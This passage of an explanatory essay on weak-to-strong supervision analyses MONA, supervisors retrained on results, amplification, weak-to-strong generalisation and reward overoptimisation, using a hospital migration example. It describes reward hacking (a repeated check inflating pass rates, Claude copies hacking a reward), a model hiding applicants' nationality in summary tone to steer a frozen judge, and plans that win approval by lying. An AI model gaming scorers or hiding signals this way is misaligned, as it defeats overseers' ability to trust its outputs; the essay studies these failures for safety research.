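where *d* is the supervisor's preference for the safer plan and *g* is the other plan's advantage in results. A strong objection to a method that brings only a small gain survives a good deal of training on results. A mild preference against a very profitable method does not.

In the earlier repeated-check example, the supervisor preferred varied checks by only 0.1 (*d*), while repeating one check raised the pass rate by 0.4 (*g*). The hack therefore scores higher than varied checks once results have a weight of more than 0.2. A preference that was enough to prevent the hack under MONA with a frozen supervisor gives much less protection if the supervisor learns from the pass rate.

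### Learning facts without losing values

The scores for plans B and C rise together in the table, with C always exactly 0.1 ahead. The supervisor initially scored both plans 0.7 below their actual results. It scored plan C too low because it lacked the knowledge to assess the plan, and plan B because it penalizes lying. A result doesn't show which of these reasons caused the low score, so training the total score towards the result removes the penalty for lying at the same rate as it corrects the mistake about plan C.

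Suppose the hospital carries out 1,000 plans from a model trained on the frozen supervisor's scores. About 31 will be plan C, and all the departments will switch each time. That may be enough for the supervisor to learn that the calendar changes work. But about 29 will be plan B, which gets 90% of departments to switch, so the supervisor will see nearly as much evidence that lying works.

Developers could try to train only the supervisor's prediction on results, which would require the supervisor to report its prediction and its objection separately. As calculated earlier, a supervisor that understood plan C and still objected to lying would lead the stronger model to propose C 97% of the time, which is much better than any row of the table. But if the same network produces both numbers, training one may also change the other. The supervisor may also have expressed some of its dislike of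 lying as pessimism about whether lies work, and training on accurate results would remove that pessimism.

Another problem arises if the recorded result is misleading. A supervisor that learned to predict the share of checks passed would correctly predict 100% for the repeated check. Better prediction helps only to the extent that the recorded result reflects what the hospital wants.

### Light training, repeated

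"Light" training may describe one round but not the total after many. Suppose each round moves the supervisor's scores 5% of the remaining way towards the results. After *n* rounds the weight on results is

*w* = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

The repeated check takes the lead after 5 rounds, plan C after 11, and plan B after 17. Each update is small, so someone comparing the supervisor with last week's version would see little change.

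Pulling the supervisor back towards its original scores can stop this, much as a KL penalty keeps a model near its reference. If each round moves the scores towards the results with strength *b* and back towards the original scores with strength *a*, the weight settles at *b* / (*a* + *b*). To keep the weight below 0.2, *a* has to be more than four times *b*. But a weight that low also prevents the supervisor from learning that plan C works, since C needs a weight of at least 0.43 to overtake the honest plan.

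These calculations assume that every score moves at the same rate, which real training won't ensure. A supervisor might stop marking down lies within a few rounds while still marking down calendar changes, or the reverse. So the sceptic's point about half-trained supervisors still holds. Light training may well preserve the values developers care about, but developers can't tell whether it has from the amount of training alone.

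### Results that enter through a frozen model

A frozen supervisor's score can still depend on results. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a version of the loan task. They gave the summary to a frozen model, let that model accept or reject the application, and used the reward for its decision as approval in place of a monitor's rating. They kept the rest of MONA unchanged.

The model being trained quickly learned to put the applicant's nationality into the tone of its summary. The frozen model treated gloomy summaries as reasons to reject and cheerful ones as reasons to accept, so it used nationality without any sign of doing so. The researchers swapped the nationality on the applications and found that the decisions depended on it.

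Hinting only required the frozen model to respond predictably to tone. The frozen model had learned nothing and took no part in a scheme. With rewards of 1 and −1, the average reward is 2*q* − 1 if the frozen model follows the tone with probability *q*, compared with at most 0.4 for honest decisions. Hinting therefore earns more reward than an honest summary when *q* is above 0.7. MONA had removed the model's incentive to coordinate with its own later step, but basing approval on a roll-out, meaning a trial run of the rest of the task, created an incentive to steer the model that took over.

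This complicates Lee's version, in which the weaker model uses the ideas as well as judging them. If the weaker model reads an idea and predicts how well it will work, the setup resembles MONA. If it tries the idea and then scores the stronger model on the result, the setup resembles the roll-out experiment, even if the weaker model's weights are frozen. In the thread, a participant who had worked on MONA described a similar scheme of their own, incremental steering, which runs the weaker model forward and rewards the stronger one for the outcome. They said one advantage was its firmer grounding in real results, but warned that the stronger model might manipulate the weaker one into a multi-step hack.

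### An ordering of approval methods

Farquhar and colleagues list six methods of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Later methods make approval depend more on what the agent achieves. The table applies each method to the list of checks for the hospital's records.

| Who or what determines approval | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the step would help if the overseer finished the task | The supervisor approves checks that it could use in its own migration |
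| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The supervisor rates the checks without seeing the copying |
| A more powerful predictor forecasts the outcome | A forecasting system estimates how the migration will go |
| The overseer's policy finishes the task | A frozen model copies the records, and its result becomes the approval |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The stronger model migrates a simulated database |
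| The agent finishes the task in reality | The stronger model migrates the real database |

The last method is ordinary reinforcement learning and has no safety benefit. Using a simulator also loses most of the safety benefit, but it gives the agent no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks.

Using a stronger predictor is the most tempting choice for a supervisor that can't understand plan C, because the predictor could give C the full 1.0 while the supervisor still subtracts 0.7 from plan B for lying. However, a commenter on the blog post observed that traders in a prediction market might correctly guess that a plan will lead to whatever counts as success without knowing how. The person who replied agreed that nobody could then claim that individual people understand the strategy. Using the predictor also requires a separate reason to trust it, although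 the weaker model was supposed to be the source of trust.

This ordering doesn't include a supervisor trained on past results. Such a supervisor rates a plan before anyone knows that plan's result, as approval requires, but earlier results have shaped the rating. In the post, Farquhar and colleagues exclude step rewards "reverse-engineered from outcomes", which seems to rule out a supervisor retrained on how the stronger model's own steps turned out.

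It might matter whose results the supervisor learns from. It could learn which checks catch errors from records of 500 migrations that people carried out before the project began, which the stronger model did not influence. If the supervisor instead learns from the stronger model's migrations, every hack that raises the measured result becomes an example that trains the supervisor to favour that hack. This can happen without the stronger model planning it. The model occasionally writes a list with the repeated check, the pass rate is perfect, the supervisor learns to rate such lists highly, and ordinary MONA updates then make them more common.

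Results do have one clear use, which is reducing flattery. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to show overseers the simulated outcome of an AI's action before they rate it. This hindsight makes it harder for a bad answer to earn approval by sounding good. For future systems that exceed human abilities, Farquhar and colleagues still prefer approval without hindsight, because hindsight makes multi-step hacks possible again. They would use other methods to deal with flattery.

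### Approval from trained classifiers

In theory, approval should become less safe as it depends more on results. Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to test this across the whole ordering in a realistic setting. Heath began testing the ordering in Camera Dropbox, the grid with the blocked camera.

Heath replaced the original, exact approval with two simple classifiers trained on sampled moves. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended play, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the difference between these probabilities. Heath varied the number of training samples and tried different ways of calibrating the classifiers (adjusting their probabilities to match how often they are right).

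In the best run with trained classifiers, the agent never hacked the reward, but it played as intended in only 11.9% of cases and did neither in the other 88%. In the original team's data with exact approval, the agent played as intended in 99.9% of cases.

The run used 512 samples for the classifiers and 1,536 training steps for the agent. The original experiment trained the agent for about a million steps, roughly 650 times as many. Part of the difference between 11.9% and 99.9% could therefore come from the length of training rather than the quality of approval. Heath also ran most configurations only once.

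The absence of hacking is hard to interpret for the same reason. Blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes takes more skill than pushing in one, and this agent seldom managed one. Heath says that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that longer training might either produce competent play or bring the hack back. The study shows that the software for testing trained approval works, but it gives little evidence about which outcome longer training would produce.

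Heath's classifiers also had an advantage that a weak supervisor would lack. Someone could label every hack in a sixteen-square grid, so one classifier could learn directly what hacking looks like.

### Training the scorer alongside the model

A supervisor can keep learning without being trained on results. A participant in the MONA thread proposed retraining it on human judgments throughout. A person sees a problem, an intended solution, part of the model's reasoning and two possible next steps. Two AI debaters argue for the steps until the person is convinced, and the person chooses the better one. Under the instructions, the person should mark down a leap they can't follow, even if it is correct. A judge model learns to imitate the person's choices, and its judgments supply the approval scores.

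This is a version of refreshing a reward model, where developers collect new preferences on the model's latest outputs and train the scorer on them. It helps with one weakness of a frozen supervisor, which may never have seen the kinds of plans the stronger model now writes. Because the new examples come from people's judgments, the success of plan B doesn't by itself make the scorer more tolerant of lying. But the scorer's standards can still change if the debaters persuade people to accept worse plans. Plan C will also keep its low score until someone can explain it. The participant also expected the person's task to get harder as the model's reasoning gets longer.

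In *prover–verifier* training, the scorer learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones while the other model learns to convince it. The scorer's standards depend on how developers define "correct". In arithmetic, training against an answer key pushes the scorer to become stricter as the other model's mistakes become more persuasive. The hospital has no answer key for honesty. If the hospital counts a plan as correct when most departments switch in time, the scorer will learn to accept plan B.

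Another commenter suggested making the judges copies of the agent with more time to think, so that they improve as the agent does. The participant who proposed human judgments thought this would probably make sense, unless the copies might collude. *Self-rewarding* training uses a single model to write answers, score them and train on the scores. The scorer keeps pace with the model it judges, but there is no longer a weaker, trusted model. Every update to the stronger model's behaviour also changes the network that scores it.

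The supervisor's standards will therefore probably drift toward whatever it trains on, but how far is an open question. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath measured how a supervisor's standards change when it keeps learning alongside the agent. Developers could check for drift by having the supervisor score the same set of plans after every round. Plan C's score should rise as the supervisor learns about calendars, so a change in the average score is weak evidence of drift. The useful test plans are those that succeed by unacceptable means, like plan B. If plan B's score climbs from 0.2 to 0.5, the supervisor is penalizing lying less, and developers can return to an earlier version. The test covers only the unacceptable means that somebody thought to include.

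## A supervisor that knows less than the model it scores

A supervisor can keep its standards stable and still misjudge a plan it doesn't understand. In 2016, Christiano wrote about the *reward engineering problem*, a term from the researcher Daniel Dewey. The problem is how to set rewards so that an agent that learns to earn high ones also behaves well. To make it manageable, Christiano assumed the overseer is smarter than the agent. Lee's proposal deliberately drops this assumption by having a weaker model score a stronger one.

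### Why Christiano assumed a smarter overseer

Christiano argued that an overseer's ratings work as a reward if the overseer knows more than the agent about which actions are good. The agent's best guess at an action's rating is then also its best guess at how good the action is, so it makes the same choice whether it is trying to please the overseer or to do well.

Suppose a plan for the hospital's calendars works if the calendar server accepts outside changes and fails if it doesn't. The agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the server accepts them. The overseer knows whether it does, and will score the plan 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. The agent therefore expects a score of 0.7, which is also its estimate of the plan's chance of working. It would expect a higher score for proposing a plan it thinks is 80% likely to work.

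Now suppose the agent knows that the server rejects outside changes, while the overseer still thinks there is a 70% chance that it accepts them. The agent knows the plan will fail, but the plan scores 0.7, higher than the 0.6 for the honest plan A.

In symbols, let *G* be how good an action is and *S* the overseer's honest estimate of *G*. If the overseer knows everything the agent knows, then

E[*S* | what the agent knows] = E[*G* | what the agent knows].

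If the agent knows something the overseer doesn't, the two sides can differ, and training rewards the agent for the left-hand side.

Even an overseer that is smarter than the agent can lack information. Christiano's example is an agent that should draw an original picture but copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent only has to look at one picture, but the overseer may have to compare the result with every existing picture. The overseer could look at how the agent produced its answer, or developers could train the agent to explain itself. However, a helpful explanation will sometimes lower the agent's rating. Christiano hoped that an overseer with a good explanation would recognize attempts to exploit its biases, and found this especially plausible because the overseer was smarter. A weaker supervisor might not recognize those attempts, even with the same explanation.

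The same assumption appears in the comments on *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*. A reader worried that an agent would learn to hack its judges, and someone replied by questioning why anyone would expect this of a system with less than human ability. That reassurance doesn't apply when the judge is weaker than the agent.

### Amplification

Christiano proposes *amplification* to keep the overseer more capable than the agent it scores. The overseer gets more time, more tools and copies of itself, so that a group of models working for hours scores what a single model wrote in a minute. Developers train an agent on the group's scores, then build the next group from copies of the new agent, so the overseer improves along with the agent.

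Suppose plan C, which the hospital's supervisor can't follow, consists of 400 changes to the order in which calendars refresh. One copy of the supervisor loses track, but 400 copies could examine one change each, and another copy could combine their reports. This works if each change is either harmless or harmful by itself. If the harm comes from two changes interacting, there are 79,800 pairs to check, and if it takes three, there are over 10 million combinations. Christiano acknowledged that such evaluations might take too much computation to be practical and would need to be combined with methods that learn from fewer of them.

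Developers could also amplify a weak supervisor by having copies of it work together, which might restore Christiano's condition on problems that split into small parts. But they can't keep the overseer ahead in the usual way, by building the next group of copies from the newly trained agent, because that agent is the untrusted model. If the weak supervisor stays frozen, its copies won't improve as the stronger model does.

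### When judging is easier than having the idea

Without a smarter overseer, the proposal relies on good plans being easier to recognise than to write. This is truer in some of Lee's three cases than in others.

As a rough illustration, suppose half of the stronger model's plans are good and the supervisor either approves or rejects each plan. Training continues until the model writes only plans that the supervisor approves, without changing how likely those plans are relative to each other. The earlier formula for the trained model gives this result as β approaches zero.

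| | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Share of good plans after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging is easy | 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Judging is hard, but easier than having the idea | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Judging is harder than having the idea | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An appointment timetable is easy to judge because anyone can check it for double bookings, even if it took days to write. For tasks like this, the supervisor's predictions are nearly as good as seeing the results, so the stronger model can learn both what works and which methods the supervisor prefers.

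If judging a plan is hard but still easier than coming up with one, training raises the stronger model's share of good plans from 50% to 73%, even if the supervisor could write a good plan only one time in five. But the remaining bad plans are all ones that the supervisor wrongly approves. Their share of the model's plans rises from 15% before training to 27% afterwards, so the supervisor's misjudgments have transferred along with its judgment. Lee worried that the stronger model would become too sycophantic in this case.

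Judging whether a picture is original is harder than having the idea for it. The supervisor's approval doesn't depend on whether the picture is original, so training doesn't change the share of original pictures. Training can lower that share if the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern, as when the supervisor gave plan C a low score because it couldn't understand the plan. The supervisor can still pass on preferences about things it can see, such as polite wording.

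A supervisor may know enough to judge a plan's results but not its methods. Suppose a model plans to make departments switch by announcing that the old database will be shut down on the 20th. The supervisor could easily see that this would work, but to notice the lie, it has to know that nobody plans to shut the database down. If it doesn't know, training would pass on its good judgment of what works without its dislike of lying.

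### Learning from a weaker model's labels

A weak supervisor might only have to draw out knowledge the stronger model already has. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some idea whether the code does what the user asked. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* occurs when the student turns out more accurate than the model that labelled its data. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, and measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

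PGR = (student − weak model) / (larger model trained on correct answers − weak model).

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the comparison model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, including ethics | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers, which raised the figure for the widest gap from about 25% to nearly 80% |
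| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% when the models were closer in size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations, which recovered roughly another 10–20% |

Predicting preferences is the closest of these tasks to passing on a supervisor's values, and it gave the poorest results. Burns and colleagues raised the figure to about 30–40% by also stopping training at the best moment, but they needed the correct answers to find that moment. They leave open why this task differs from the language datasets. They measured only how accurately the student predicted preferences, and did not train another model on its scores.

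These experiments are now three years old, and later work has recovered much more of the gap on some data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment on a chat dataset, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the weak teacher and a 4-billion-parameter one as the student. Two researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days. Several copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, then reached 97% in five more days, for about $18,000.

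The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the copies of Claude had access to an evaluation server, so they could choose their methods by how well earlier attempts had done. A developer who can't check the stronger model's work would have no such server. According to the article's headline, the results vanished in production. Anthropic reports that the copies hacked the reward in ways the company had not anticipated.

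### Pointing to a concept the model nearly has

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) explain mathematically how a weak model can draw out knowledge that a stronger model already has. They represent each text as a list of *d* numbers, and the true reward as a sum of parts, one for each task. Each part depends on a single direction in the space of texts. One direction might correspond to a plan's honesty, for example, and another to its clarity.

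In this setup, earlier training has narrowed the search for each direction to a smaller space of *s* dimensions. The stronger model generates texts, the weak model scores them, and the stronger model adjusts its own estimate of the reward. Awano and Suzuki prove that the stronger model finds the right direction after about *s*^(3/2) examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If *d* is 10,000 and *s* is 100, that is about 1,000 examples. In the same setting, the weak model can need around 10 billion examples to find the direction from noisy measurements of the true reward.

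The student also keeps its knowledge of the other tasks, provided enough of the network is devoted to them. This would matter if developers wanted to teach a model honesty without losing its understanding of calendars. Ordinary training on the true reward can damage the model's knowledge of tasks whose directions resemble the target task's.

But the proof requires a weak model that has already found the direction fairly precisely, and it doesn't guarantee that the stronger model will get any closer. If the weak model confuses honesty with sounding candid, the stronger model could efficiently learn to recognise a candid tone instead of honesty. The proof also covers only two-layer networks, which Awano and Suzuki tested on synthetic data. As in Lee's proposal, the stronger model writes the texts and the weak model scores them, but here the stronger model learns to estimate the reward rather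 than to write texts that score well.

### Which errors the student copies

Supervisors that make the same number of mistakes can produce very different students. Burns and colleagues created sets of labels with equal accuracy but different kinds of error. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but quickly learned to copy the errors when the labels were wrong on the longest texts.

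Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, express this exactly for a simplified student. Let *f* be the correct answers and *e* the supervisor's errors, so that its labels are *f* + *e*. The student can only represent certain patterns. Write *P* for the part of anything that it can represent and *Q* for the part it can't. With unlimited labels, the student learns *P*(*f* + *e*). It copies *Pe*, leaves out *Qe*, and also misses *Qf*, the part of the correct answers that it can't represent. Writing ‖·‖² for the average squared size,

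supervisor's error = ‖*Pe*‖² + ‖*Qe*‖²

student's error = ‖*Pe*‖² + ‖*Qf*‖²

student's gain = ‖*Qe*‖² − ‖*Qf*‖².

The student therefore outperforms its supervisor if the error it filters out is greater than the part of the truth it loses. If several supervisors label the data, their weighted average error replaces *e*.

In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This would happen, for instance, if the student misses a part of the truth, which adds 2 to its error, and the supervisors' error consists of one pattern that adds 4 and another that adds 1. If the student can't represent the larger pattern, it copies only the smaller one, and its error is 1 + 2 = 3. If it can represent the larger pattern but not the smaller, its error is 4 + 2 = 6, which is higher than its supervisors'.

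Developers can't always tell from the supervisor's labels which of these will happen. Li and Cai construct two situations that look identical to anyone without correct answers. In one, the student's error is 3 lower than a given supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher. Training many candidate students on unlimited unlabelled data would not reveal the difference, so someone has to supply at least a few correct labels. The hospital would need someone who can tell which of a few difficult plans are really honest.

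The exact result holds for *linear* learners, whose output is a fixed linear function of the labels, and for squared error. A large language model trained in the ordinary way is more complex and less predictable. Still, the formula suggests a problem for very capable students. As a student becomes able to represent more patterns, *Qe* shrinks, so the student filters out fewer errors.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, but those students trained briefly on limited data. They note that with infinite data, plain training on the labels should lead to perfect imitation. They also made imitation easy by adding the weak model's opinion to every question. The average share of the performance gap recovered then fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the method that rewards confidence. A model trained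 for a long time on one supervisor's scores will probably be good at predicting that supervisor's opinion, so Lee's proposal could run into the same problem.

### Scorers on unfamiliar preferences

A student can also do well on the kind of data it learned from and badly elsewhere. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* with reward models, the kind of scorer developers would need. They used three public datasets of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. In each experiment, a small Llama or Qwen model learned from one dataset and labelled pairs of answers for an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family. The researchers then tested both models on that dataset and the others in its category.

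The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the student's accuracy and the weak model's.

| Method and training data | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Qwen, Anthropic Harmless) | +1.48 | +0.52 on RAIL |
| SEAM (Llama, HelpSteer3) | −15.67 | +9.95 on Anthropic Helpful, +6.25 on UltraFeedback |
| ANCHOR (Qwen, HelpSteer3) | +0.33 | +4.69 on UltraFeedback, −2.61 on Anthropic Helpful |

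In SEAM, an earlier method, the strong model writes reasons based on principles, and the weak model chooses the final label. Students trained this way sometimes did much better on new datasets but much worse on their training dataset.

Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels replaces some of the student's broad knowledge with features of one dataset. Their method, ANCHOR, therefore penalises the student when its internal representation of an answer moves too far from that of a frozen copy. This resembles the KL penalty, but it applies to internal activity instead of output probabilities. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but the table shows that its students could still do worse than their supervisors on a new dataset.

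The experiments also show that the usual measure can be misleading. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap on PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset, but scored −0.39 for transfer to Anthropic Harmless. A percentage that large means the gap between the weak model and the comparison model was tiny. For example, a gain of 1.23 points would produce it if the gap were only 0.08 points.

These tests come closer than most to measuring agreement in new situations, but they compare the student's choices with people's preferences, not the supervisor's. The people who labelled the different datasets also followed different instructions and may have had different ideas of what is helpful, so some of the apparent failures could be disagreements between people.

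### Fitting labels and maximising scores

These students learned to reproduce labels on texts chosen by someone else. In Lee's proposal, the stronger model learns to write whatever the supervisor scores highest, so the supervisor's errors affect it differently.

Suppose the supervisor wrongly trusts any plan that claims to have passed an outside audit, and 1% of the plans in a dataset make this claim. A student that learns to label plans like the supervisor may copy this error, but the error will make it wrong about at most 1% of the dataset. The student may not copy the error if the pattern is hard to learn or training stops early enough.

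A model that earns reward for its plans controls how often they claim to have passed an audit. Suppose 1% of its plans make this claim before training, and the supervisor scores those plans at 1.0 and all others at 0.5. With β at 0.1, the earlier formula multiplies the odds of the claim by exp(5), or about 148, so 60% of the plans make it after training.

A student fitting labels gets the answer wrong if it copies the error, but a model maximising scores earns a higher score by copying it, so training doesn't push the model to filter the error out. This is true even if the model can detect that the audit claim is worthless, because the score stays the same. Good results in weak-to-strong generalisation therefore don't show that a stronger model would avoid its supervisor's mistakes when trained on the supervisor's scores.

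This argument applies to errors with a pattern that the model can find. If a supervisor's scores for the same plan vary slightly at random, the differences average out over many updates. The effect of less regular errors may depend on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with noisy rewards, very little data, or rewards that stood in for correct answers. Whether the models improved on new problems depended largely on their characteristics before this training. Models that quickly reached a high reward and then stopped improving gave correct answers that their reasoning didn't support. Training them first on worked examples of reasoning restored their ability to generalise.

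### Training a stronger scorer first

Developers could try to get the benefits of filtering by training in two stages. They would first train a copy of the stronger model to predict the weak supervisor's labels. If the copy was more accurate than the supervisor, it would become the scorer, and the stronger model would train on its scores. Burns and colleagues suggest something similar for future systems. Ideally, the ability they draw out of a model would be reliable enough to turn into a reward that another model can safely maximise, but they leave the question of whether this is feasible to later work.

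The hospital would gain a scorer that might understand plan C and give it the full 1.0. The scorer might also recognise lies that the supervisor misses, if it learned from the supervisor to penalise lying in general. But if it learned to penalise only the lies that the supervisor noticed, it would approve of the cleverer ones.

The new scorer warrants less trust than the weak supervisor it replaces, because it has neither the supervisor's long record nor its light training. It starts from the stronger model's weights, and Christian and colleagues found that a reward model keeps some of the biases of the model it started from even after extensive preference training. The scorer is also closely related to the model it scores, and Kim and Choi detected the transfer of hidden traits only when the two models were closely related.

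One of the assumptions Burns and colleagues state is that models fresh from pretraining have no long-term goals and so aren't *deceptively aligned*, meaning that they don't merely pretend to share people's aims. Lee's proposal instead assumes that nobody should trust the stronger model in advance. Burns and colleagues' assumption may be reasonable if developers begin with a model that hasn't had any reinforcement learning, but if the model has already had a lot of it, they are assuming away one of the main reasons for having a weak supervisor.

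They also assume that the scorer stays accurate while another model maximises its scores, or that a little training is enough. Le and colleagues' results make this harder to accept. Reinforcement learning steadily changes the texts the scorer evaluates, so a scorer that does well only on familiar data will lose accuracy as training goes on. Developers could keep using the weak supervisor to check the scores, but it is least useful on the plans for which they wanted a better scorer.

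### Weak models as critics

A weaker model may be able to help without giving a score. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. The critic can say that the reasoning is incomplete or that the answer overlooks a condition without knowing the right answer.

The table shows the strong model's success rate on three tests, with one attempt and with 16 attempts per question. With 16 attempts, a question counts as solved if any answer is right.

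| Test | One attempt, alone | One attempt, with a critic | 16 attempts, alone | 16 attempts, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (mathematics) | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

In the mathematics test, the critic itself solved only 40% of the problems in one attempt. Its help raised the strong model's score from 43 to 45 out of 60, an encouraging but small gain.

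Some of the improvement probably comes from having a second try. Jin and colleagues also gave the strong model critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one elsewhere in the experiment. With these critiques, the model still got 68.3% right in one attempt on the instruction test, compared with 61.6% on its own. Having the model revise its answer without any criticism would have helped to separate the effect of a second try from the effect of the critique. On the science questions, the bad critiques hurt performance. With four attempts, the model solved 68.2% with them and 74.8% without any critique.

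Because bad critiques can do harm, Jin and colleagues train only on critiques that are relevant and useful and that lead to a correct revised answer. The strong model then learns to write, without the critique, what it would have written with it. As in the log-ratio methods, it gets guidance on every token instead of a single score. But this filtering requires knowing which answers are correct, so results affect training directly and not only through the weak model's predictions, which Lee's proposal was meant to prevent. A critique that made plan B more honest but less effective could fail a filter based on how many departments switch.

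In the hospital example, a weak critic might ask whether anyone has decided to shut down the old database on the 20th. A stronger model trying to write an honest plan would use the question to correct the announcement, but one trying to get every department to switch could use it to make the lie more convincing, perhaps by adding an invented memo.

A critic's questions also can't cover something it fails to detect. Jin and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yang and colleagues, who found strong models that satisfied weak supervision on questions within the supervisor's knowledge but remained misaligned on questions outside it.

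## Optimising against the supervisor's mistakes

A supervisor that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about the plans it scores highest, because a plan can score highly when the supervisor overrates it. Training towards high scores therefore favours overrated plans as well as good ones.

Suppose the stronger model writes 100 plans for one task, and the hospital keeps the plan with the highest score. Each score is the plan's true quality plus the supervisor's error. Across plans, quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan has an expected score of about 3.55.

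Quality and error have the same variance, so on average each makes up half of the winning score. The winning plan's expected quality is about 1.77, and the supervisor overrates it by the same amount on average. That is still much better than an average plan, but a supervisor that made no errors would have picked a plan with an expected quality of 2.51.

The general rule, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, is

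expected quality = score × *V*q / (*V*q + *V*e),

where *V*q and *V*e are the variances of quality and error, and both average zero. If the error's standard deviation were 2, only a fifth of the winning score would be quality. Under this rule, a higher score always means a higher expected quality. Keeping the best of 10,000 plans instead of 100 raises the winner's expected quality from 1.77 to 2.72. Errors of this kind waste part of the gain, but more selection never makes the result worse.

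### A few very large errors

That reassurance depends on large errors being as rare as large differences in quality. Suppose another supervisor is usually more accurate, but occasionally overrates a plan enormously. The chance that its error exceeds *z* is 1/*z*³, for any *z* above 1. Its average error is 1.5, but that raises every plan's score equally and doesn't affect which plan scores highest. Such a distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution.

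In ordinary tests, this supervisor looks better than the first. Its errors have a standard deviation of 0.87 instead of 1. Given two random plans, it picks the better one more than 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the first supervisor.

But suppose the hospital chooses the plan with the highest score out of 10,000. The highest quality among them is about 3.9 and the largest error is about 29, so the chosen plan is almost always the one with the largest error. Because error doesn't depend on quality, that plan is otherwise ordinary, with an expected quality of only about 0.17. With a million plans, the expected quality falls to 0.04, compared with 3.44 for the first supervisor.

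With heavy-tailed errors, about one plan in 8,000 gets an error of 20 or more, while a plan with a true quality of even 10 practically never occurs. A plan that scores 20 is therefore almost certainly an ordinary plan with a huge error. With normal errors, a very large error is as improbable as very high quality, so a plan with a high score most likely has some of each.

Scoring plans out of ten rules out an error of 29 but doesn't remove the problem. If honest plans earn at most 8 and a certain kind of nonsense earns 10, choosing the highest-scoring plan means choosing the nonsense whenever the model writes any.

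### The laws of 2022

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far a developer can optimise a model against a reward model before quality suffers. Asking people to judge every output would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and used the gold model to measure how much the answers had really improved.

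They compared reinforcement learning with *best-of-n sampling*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, as in the example of the 100 plans. They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 3.6 when *n* is 100. The improvement in the gold score followed two formulas:

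best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*).

α describes how quickly optimisation improves quality at first, and β how strongly further optimisation then lowers it (this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty). Under the first formula, quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Under the second, quality peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000.

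Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to optimised answers no longer resembling the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after extra length has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the decline, because with such errors more selection never makes the results worse.

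Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing.

The size of the model being trained had little effect on over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues optimised models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a reward model with 12 million. The larger model started out better and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between its score and its true quality. This is encouraging for weak supervision, because the more capable model did not exploit the scorer any faster. But the comparison covered only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warned that their scaling laws may not hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the scorer deliberately.

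### What the preference data can support

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the formula these laws give for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

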